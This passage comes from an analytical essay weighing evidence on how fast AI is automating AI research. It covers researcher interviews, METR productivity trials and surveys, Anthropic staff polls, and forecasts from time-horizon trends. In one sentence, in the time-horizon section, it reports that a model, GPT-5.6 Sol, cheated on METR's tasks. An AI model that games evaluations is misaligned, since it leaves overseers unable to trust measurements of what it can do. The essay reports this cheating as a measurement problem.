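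All the researchers expected far less than a 900-fold speed-up, and Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times. If every doubling of labour helps by the same percentage, each doubling makes progress only 7% to 36% faster. The table of doublings in the first section assumed that twice the labour finishes a job in half the time. If the researchers are even roughly right, that assumption greatly overstates the benefit of extra labour when computing for experiments does not grow with the workforce.

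### What would hold progress back

Most of Forethought's participants named computing power for experiments as the main bottleneck. The scenario they were given made this answer more likely, because it assumed that labour became abundant while computing power followed its previous trend. The questions in the other two studies were more open, and three of Owen's eight participants and 11 of the 25 in the study by Field and colleagues mentioned computing power as a limit.

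Interviewees meant different things when they discussed computing as a constraint, so combining their answers would exaggerate how much they agreed. Owen's participants worried that AI agents would need a lot of computing, which companies might prefer to spend on experiments. Forethought's scenario removed that problem by supplying enough chips to run the AI copies. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed considered computing an engineering problem that further growth would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

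Forethought's participants based some of their claims about computing on experience. One said that experiments already wait in a queue for chips. Others said that coding time usually limits small experiments, and that large ones lose little time to bugs because teams try them at small scale first. Faster coding should therefore help small experiments most. Whether many small experiments could replace a few large ones is more speculative. One participant pointed out that training on human ratings works for large models but may not work for small ones. Estimates of the speed-up from running experiments at smaller scale whenever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold.

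Research judgement was the other common answer. Fifteen of the 25 people distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. The student also noted that experts with decades of experience have trouble picking the good ideas, though this doesn't show that AI will always have the same trouble.

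The argument from diminishing returns was the least supported by observation. One of Forethought's interviewees expected that, once AI had made the easy improvements, better algorithms would bring smaller and smaller gains unless computing power also grew. The published interviews contain no measurement of how quickly this would happen.

### Four pictures of the same future

The CSET workshop in July 2025 brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works:

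- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research and soon overcomes each bottleneck. Its boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and more.
- **Fizzle:** AI also does a growing share, but the results are too small to drive further gains, and progress levels off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates some work, such as writing code, but not other work, such as devising new research programmes. The work left to people limits the whole. The name comes from a rule about speeding up computers.
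- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over a task, people find that progress needs some new kind of contribution from them. Research may move very fast, but people remain central to it.

People who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress could each interpret the same evidence to fit their view. Models in 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which could suggest that they lacked general intelligence or merely that they needed better software tools. A rising share of automated tasks could mean that the rest would soon follow, or that AI had started with tasks that are unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do, which would support the expanding-pie picture.

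Workshop participants also gave a few first-hand reports. A successful machine learning researcher said that AI did well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Neither report shows how much faster the companies' models were improving as a result.

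### Company researchers and academics

Field and colleagues found that 20 of their 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. People can call a risk severe without thinking it likely, so this is not a forecast of a fast take-off. Field (2026) adds in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that 16 of the 25 expressed doubt about the feedback loop at some point, so at least 11 participants both gave the risk this ranking and expressed doubt about the loop. Of the 21 who gave a clear view of the path to automated research, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human researchers.

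Some of these counts depend on how the team interpreted long conversations. Field alone sorted the reasons people gave into themes. For broader categories, including how serious a risk each person saw, the team gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and asked it to choose a position or mark the answer as unclear. They did not measure how often two readers would agree, which matters most for people who expressed both belief and doubt in the same interview.

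Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics were more divided, more often saw major obstacles, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and a company researcher who expected change to be gradual and observable.

Participants offered three explanations for the split, according to Field. People who believe in the technology choose to work at AI companies, company researchers have watched models repeatedly exceed expectations, and companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. Only the second explanation would mean that company researchers are better informed. Academics face pressure too. One participant said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being treated as a crackpot. Interviewing the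 same people before and after they joined a company would help separate these explanations, but participants in these studies were interviewed only once.

### How many independent opinions?

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 took part. If none of the other 157 ranked the risk as highly as the majority of participants did, the share among everyone invited would be 11%. If all of them did, it would be 97%. Smaller differences between those who took part and those who didn't could also distort the result. For example, if 100 of the 182 ranked the risk that highly, and 20 of them agreed to an interview, compared with 5 of the other 82, the interviews would show 80% when the true share was 55%.

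Recruitment may have skewed the sample toward researchers who take the subject seriously. The team looked for people who had written papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", contacted people from workshops on topics such as self-improving models, and used connections from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. A researcher who thinks the subject is silly is less likely to write about it or spend an hour discussing it. The team did look for critics and asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. This probably widened the range of arguments, but it cannot make the percentages representative. Forethought says that its five participants best represent researchers who expect relatively quick progress.

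People who work together also tend to share opinions. If any two people's answers have a correlation of ρ, then by a standard statistical formula n answers carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, 25 interviews carry as much information as 4.3 independent ones. Adding the other two studies brings the total to 38 interviews but raises the independent equivalent only to 4.5, and more interviews could not raise it above 5.

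Nobody has measured ρ for these studies, but it is unlikely to be zero. One of Forethought's participants was "glad to hear" that others considered computing a bottleneck, so the interviewer had evidently passed on what earlier participants said. Participants in Field et al.'s study said their colleagues mostly agreed with them. Several based their expectations on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and one assumed for planning purposes that the trend would continue. A forecaster who adds such opinions to a forecast based on the same trend counts the evidence twice.

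The people behind the studies and forecasts also overlap. Davidson, whose discussion of scale-dependent algorithms is covered in the previous section, co-wrote the Forethought study, and Lifland, co-author of *Takeoff Forecast*, gave feedback on it. All three studies kept participants anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether anyone took part in more than one.

These problems weaken the counts of how many researchers held each view more than they weaken the reasons the researchers gave. For example, one credible report that experiments have to wait for chips is enough to show that this happens, no matter who recommended the interviewee.

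### Did engineering come before ideas?

Sampling also matters less for a prediction that later events can test. Owen's participants all expected AI to automate engineering before the creation of hypotheses. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both kinds of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing for experiments.

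The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original researchers then gave the resulting papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the original researchers said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents then tested hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, treated weak negative results as decisive, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. An AI reviewer they could consult never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. This fits the view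 of the two people who told Field and colleagues that recognising good ideas would be harder than producing them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A further run on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures. But the agents did better than most of the team expected in one respect, as nine of eleven collaborators had predicted before the experiment that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

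Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly by asking whether agents could discover a training method as good as one humans had recently invented. In the human method, which the models had never seen, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, even though the agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments. The comparison covers only one human invention.

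AI has done better at open problems with a clear score. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude looked for ways to let a weak model train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies, which formed their own hypotheses and could send results to an evaluation server, reached 0.97 in five more days. But when Anthropic applied the best method to one of its production models, it found no significant improvement.

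As in mathematics, AI can produce useful ideas before it can do all research, especially when it can check them quickly. Dividing research into engineering and ideas is too simple. Quick checks are not always enough, since the agents in Owen and Bye's test could run experiments and still fell far short.

Evidence from inside OpenAI fits the predicted order more closely. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's agents jobs in October, and the agents completed 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching such runs, and 25% of those that involved writing code for systems that run finished models. In 2024, Owen had classed monitoring as easier to automate and had listed organising large runs and improving a system's performance as uncertain. The comparison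 is rough because OpenAI's researchers choose which jobs to delegate.

OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said Codex had identified key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. At the end of November, the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a similar division of work across the industry, with AI proposing and testing its own ideas in some projects while people set priorities and judged the results.

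Owen's participants correctly predicted the order in which AI would automate research tasks, but most underestimated how quickly this would happen. Six of the eight mostly expected that, over five years, AI would assist with significant tasks rather than fully automate them. About two years later, agents could do all the engineering for the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues set. The two participants whom Owen had labelled "extremely optimistic" came closest to predicting the pace.

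The effect on take-off depends on how much work is left once AI does the engineering. Two of Owen's participants warned that researchers may need to know the details of the code to understand their results. One said that writing the code oneself, and seeing every decision it requires, is part of doing good research. If so, handing over the engineering could slow the remaining work.

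## Reported speed-ups compared with measured ones

Most estimates of how much AI already speeds up research come from asking people how much it helps them. To answer, they have to compare the work they did with what they imagine they would have done without AI. A 2025 METR experiment made it possible to check such answers.

### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running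 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. In fact, the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI took 19% longer. The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them only 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was about 50% too high. Outside experts made even less accurate predictions. After reading a detailed description of the study, 34 economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

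The measured slowdown is out of date because the models were far weaker than today's. The developers also knew their large, old projects so well that AI could add little, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The size of the slowdown was uncertain too, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if tasks took only 2% longer, the developers overestimated their speed by more than a quarter, and forecasters still rely on self-reports like theirs.

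These developers were generally reasonable judges of their own work. Their forecasts of how long a task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, which came from their own records for each task. They could say how long a task had taken, but not how long it would have taken if they had used AI instead of working without it, or the reverse. Screen recordings suggest a reason. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. They may have remembered the typing that AI saved but forgotten the time these other activities took.

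### Why the repeat failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were switching to agents that could do whole tasks. METR (2026) reported results for ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. When they could use AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to 9% more time, so neither result rules out a slowdown. METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, and by more than the figures show, but it calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

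The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. A developer might have two such jobs, plus eight others that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, a threefold speed-up. If the developer submits only the eight shorter jobs, the trial will show a 1.1-fold speed-up.

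METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept more people away. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to record their time. If a programmer supervises two agents for three hours and writes down three hours for each task, the records show six hours of work.

Developers held back some tasks in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The trial may therefore have missed some of the work that AI helped with most. But the developers' beliefs and the measurements covered the same tasks, so the missing tasks don't explain the gap between them.

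### Faster work and more valuable work

A person's speed-up also depends on which tasks one counts, because AI makes it worthwhile to do some tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. METR (2026) argues that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of someone's work is at least as large as the speed-up on the tasks they would have done without AI, and no larger than the speed-up on the tasks they do now.

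For example, suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on experiments, and AI makes that work 1.25 times as fast. AI also cuts the time to build a data dashboard from 40 hours to 4, and the researcher thinks the dashboard is worth as much as 8 hours of the old experimental work. The researcher now spends 4 hours on the dashboard and 36 on experiments, completing experiments that used to take 45 hours.

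| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 40 / 32 | 1.25× |
| Value of the week's work | (45 + 8) / 40 | 1.33× |
| Speed on the tasks done this week | (45 + 40) / 40 | 2.13× |

The researcher could truthfully report working twice as fast, though the week's work was worth only a third more. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls jobs like the dashboard "Cadillac tasks", meaning tasks where the speed-up is much larger than the gain in value.

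Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. One question asked how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The median speed-up was 3 times, while the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For one of the value questions, respondents also estimated the figure for a year earlier and predicted it for a year later. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

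METR gives several reasons to doubt that the gains were this large. Answers to two of the questions should have matched but didn't. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others' claims. It thought a fifth person did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but that this had increased the quantity of work more than its value. It knew too little about the last two to judge.

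Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The figure for March 2025 also looks doubtful, because participants in the first trial, which was running that month, thought they had made a similar gain (1.25 times) when they were working more slowly. But the survey covered different people and different work, so its figure could still be right.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

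People at AI companies can use better models than outsiders, and they report larger gains. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average they reported being 50% more productive with AI, compared with 20% a year earlier. As rough support, the company pointed to a 67% rise in code changes accepted per engineer per day. But the staff also said they would not have done 27% of their AI-assisted work without AI, so some of the extra output probably came from tasks like the dashboard.

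In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the general public. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. The question asked only about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's trial, but found the overall claim plausible.

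The figure of 4 compares working with Mythos Preview to working with no AI, so it doesn't mean that people had become four times as productive since the year before. If both surveys were accurate and measured the same thing, productivity rose from 1.5 to 4 times the no-AI level between August and March, an increase by a factor of about 2.7.

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. This survey was the company's main evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who saw a 40% chance had to give the same answer as someone who saw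 almost none.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. It told staff that their replies would help decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted only the five people who gave higher answers to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and months of public experience with the model.

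Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the surrounding tools. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but didn't do so this time.

Staff surveys can therefore err in either direction. Individuals may overrate how much AI helps them, while a survey meant to rule out a danger may understate what the model can do. Anthropic had more success checking specific claims. In the first weeks of internal use, some employees said that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The company investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a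 person had given it.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Records of output avoid some of the problems with self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per person per day to the company's codebase as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated what the increase in code might mean for research output, noting that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

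Kwa began with the Cobb-Douglas model, which economists often use for work that needs more than one input:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked thought reasonable. If researchers produce 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work, research output is multiplied by 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.8. The result depends heavily on β. If coding took a third of their time, research output would double, and if it took 70%, research output would be 4.3 times as high.

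This model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For instance, a team might test many ideas instead of thinking longer about which one to test. The opposite extreme is a strict bottleneck, in which every piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. In that case, if coding used to take half the time, even instant coding could only double research output, by Amdahl's law. Researchers who wrote only the code they needed would then at most double their code output, not raise it eightfold.

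Kwa concludes that the bottleneck cannot be strict. He also tried less extreme assumptions by changing the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily code can replace other work. The elasticity is 0 for a strict bottleneck and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas model.

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
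| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The research gain barely changes because the eightfold rise in code is the same in all three cases. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will move time from coding to other work, so they can only produce that much code if AI has made each hour of coding far more productive. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough.

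All of these results assume that researchers write code only when that is the best use of their time. Without this assumption, one could reverse Kwa's argument and say that if research does have a strict bottleneck, useful code has at most doubled, and at least three-quarters of what Anthropic's engineers now produce is surplus. One can't tell which conclusion is right from the eightfold rise alone, without also knowing how valuable the added code is.

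AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate from that data, which he calls "sketchy", is 1.83. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the Cobb-Douglas gain in research from 2.8 to 2.1. If half of the remaining code also did nothing for research, the gain would be 1.5.

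Some of the added code is certainly of little use. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but the company probably would not have paid an engineer to spend that long on them.

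Kwa doesn't think wordy code explains most of the increase. Code output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that, and he doubts that AI's style changed so much in six months. He also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, which gave gains of 2.3 to 2.7. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic result would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His central estimate of the gain from coding agents alone is about 2.5.

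Evidence from other companies gives reason for caution. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records of 22,000 developers. AI was still increasing their individual output, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than that output. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck there too, although many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human-written code.

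Lines of code are also a noisy measure of how much work someone has done. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate the size of tasks from transcripts of coding agents. For one employee in January, the number of lines explained only about 46% of the daily variation in estimated work. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably with internal data on what its code does, but a research gain of 1.5 is hard to rule out without such data.

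### From one person's speed to the company's

Even a correct estimate of how much faster individual researchers work overstates how much faster AI models improve. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs, but working faster doesn't provide either. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt offers a way to convert an individual speed-up into a speed-up in AI progress.

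Greenblatt defines a fourfold speed-up as AI being as useful to the company as if every employee, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. That would be worth much more than having four times as many employees. It is also a much stronger claim than saying that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is how many people may interpret the question.

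He then estimates that the speed of research on algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With the same chips, making staff four times as fast speeds up this research by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. But he attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. Overall progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.8, times as fast as it would be without AI. The table applies the same formula to other individual speed-ups.

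| Individual speed-up | Where the number comes from | Speed of research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | Greenblatt's own guess for Anthropic | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 2.83× | Kwa's Cobb-Douglas result | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| 4× | Anthropic's staff poll | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 5.3× | What doubling the speed of progress would take | 2.5× | 2.0× |

These exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, a fourfold individual speed-up would make progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than thirtyfold, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of the enormous AI workforce that would exist during a take-off.

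Anthropic estimates that the fourfold gain makes overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the speed of progress would take an individual speed-up about ten times larger, or around 40. Greenblatt's formula gives only 5.3, and he believes the AI Futures Project's model gives about 8. Anthropic has not published its calculation. If it defines a speed-up as Greenblatt does, it must believe that extra labour runs into bottlenecks much sooner, which would mean a slower take-off. But Anthropic may only mean that staff answers are loose impressions, and that people would say "40" when the true figure was much lower. In that case the survey would be a poor warning sign, but take-off could still be fast.

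Kwa adds that progress wouldn't be slow even if AI labour contributed little. Computing power is roughly tripling each year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies the research input by about 1.6 a year even if staff get no faster. If computing power grew eightfold over two years and the individual speed-up reached 3.5, the research input would be about 5 times as large, but AI's help to staff would account for a factor of only 2. With a fixed supply of chips, the research input would only double.

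## Forecasts from trends in task length and test scores

Estimating the rate of AI progress from staff reports requires several successive guesses. Trend forecasters avoid these by starting from tests of the models. Most recent trend forecasts use METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score.

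### How METR obtains a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon using 170 tasks. METR sets out the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses estimates.
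2. An AI agent tries each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is then half an hour.

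A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The human times come from people who were new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

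### How an index puts many tests on one scale

A test that separated the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, so no single test covers the whole period. The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it put on the same scale:

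chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply success rises with ability. Suppose a is 0.1, an old model took only an easy test, and a new model took only a hard one. Both scored 50%, so each model's ability equals the difficulty of its test. A third model took both tests and scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. The formula puts its ability 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's. The tests are therefore 20 points apart, which puts the new model 20 points ahead of the old one even though they never took the same test.

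Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models and has no other meaning. Forecasters often convert points to time horizons with the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. These rates imply that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months and every 3.7 months, respectively. These doubling times agree well with METR's recent estimates, but this is not independent confirmation, because forecasters derived the rule from models that METR had tested.

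### From seven months to 3.6

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours. The table projects the 27-hour horizon forward at both doubling rates.

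| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in one year | 3.3× | 10× |
| Horizon in November 2027 | 89 hours | 272 hours |
| Horizon in November 2028 | 291 hours | 2,740 hours |
| Horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2028 |

After one year, the faster rate gives a horizon three times as long as the slower rate does, and after two years, more than nine times as long. The forecast therefore depends far more on the choice of rate than on the exact starting point.

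The rate changed partly because METR changed its tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
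|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The starting year matters more than the tasks. A forecaster who trusted only models since 2024 would have expected nearly five times as much growth in the next year as one who used the whole record. (For the longest trend, METR kept the old results for models released before 2023.)

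An online post on this revision, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had made rapid gains by devoting more computing to reinforcement learning, and could not keep multiplying that amount once it made up a large share of their total computing. November's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is somewhat longer than the 89 days in the last row but still far shorter than the earlier seven months.

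By then, measurements of the longest horizons had become very noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports having extended the trend in January to forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. But the confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and that METR could give no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated.

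The 27 hours METR found in November is close to Cotra's original forecast, so the retraction may have been premature. The comparison is imperfect because METR had added harder tasks by then. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling about every eight months, much slower than METR's own fit, which suggests that results from the two sets of tasks shouldn't be combined into one trend.

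METR also tested models on work that needs more judgement. Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the 3.6-month doubling time describes mostly software tasks with checkable answers.

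### A one-off jump or a bending curve

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated. It fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a programming test. It fitted each curve using only the data up to a given date, predicted the next six months, and compared the prediction with the actual results.

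Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best fit across those three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

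On each accelerating measure, several other curves predicted almost as well as the two straight lines. The choice of curve matters a great deal for take-off, because two straight lines imply steady progress after a single change of pace, while a hyperbola keeps getting steeper. As with the *Great Eastern*, we can't tell from the past data which curve to extend. The accelerating measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models against automatic checks.

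### Benchmarks and real research tasks

METR has repeatedly warned against reading its horizons as the length of job one can hand to an AI. Kwa pointed out in a January note (METR, 2026) that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that an AI that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways that each take longer to fix. In another research note, METR reported that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks rarely penalize mistakes or require working with others, and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample.

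OpenAI has published the most detailed data on real work. For a report in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent classified researchers' sessions with coding agents as successes or failures and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out uncertain cases. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finished the job on their own:

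| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

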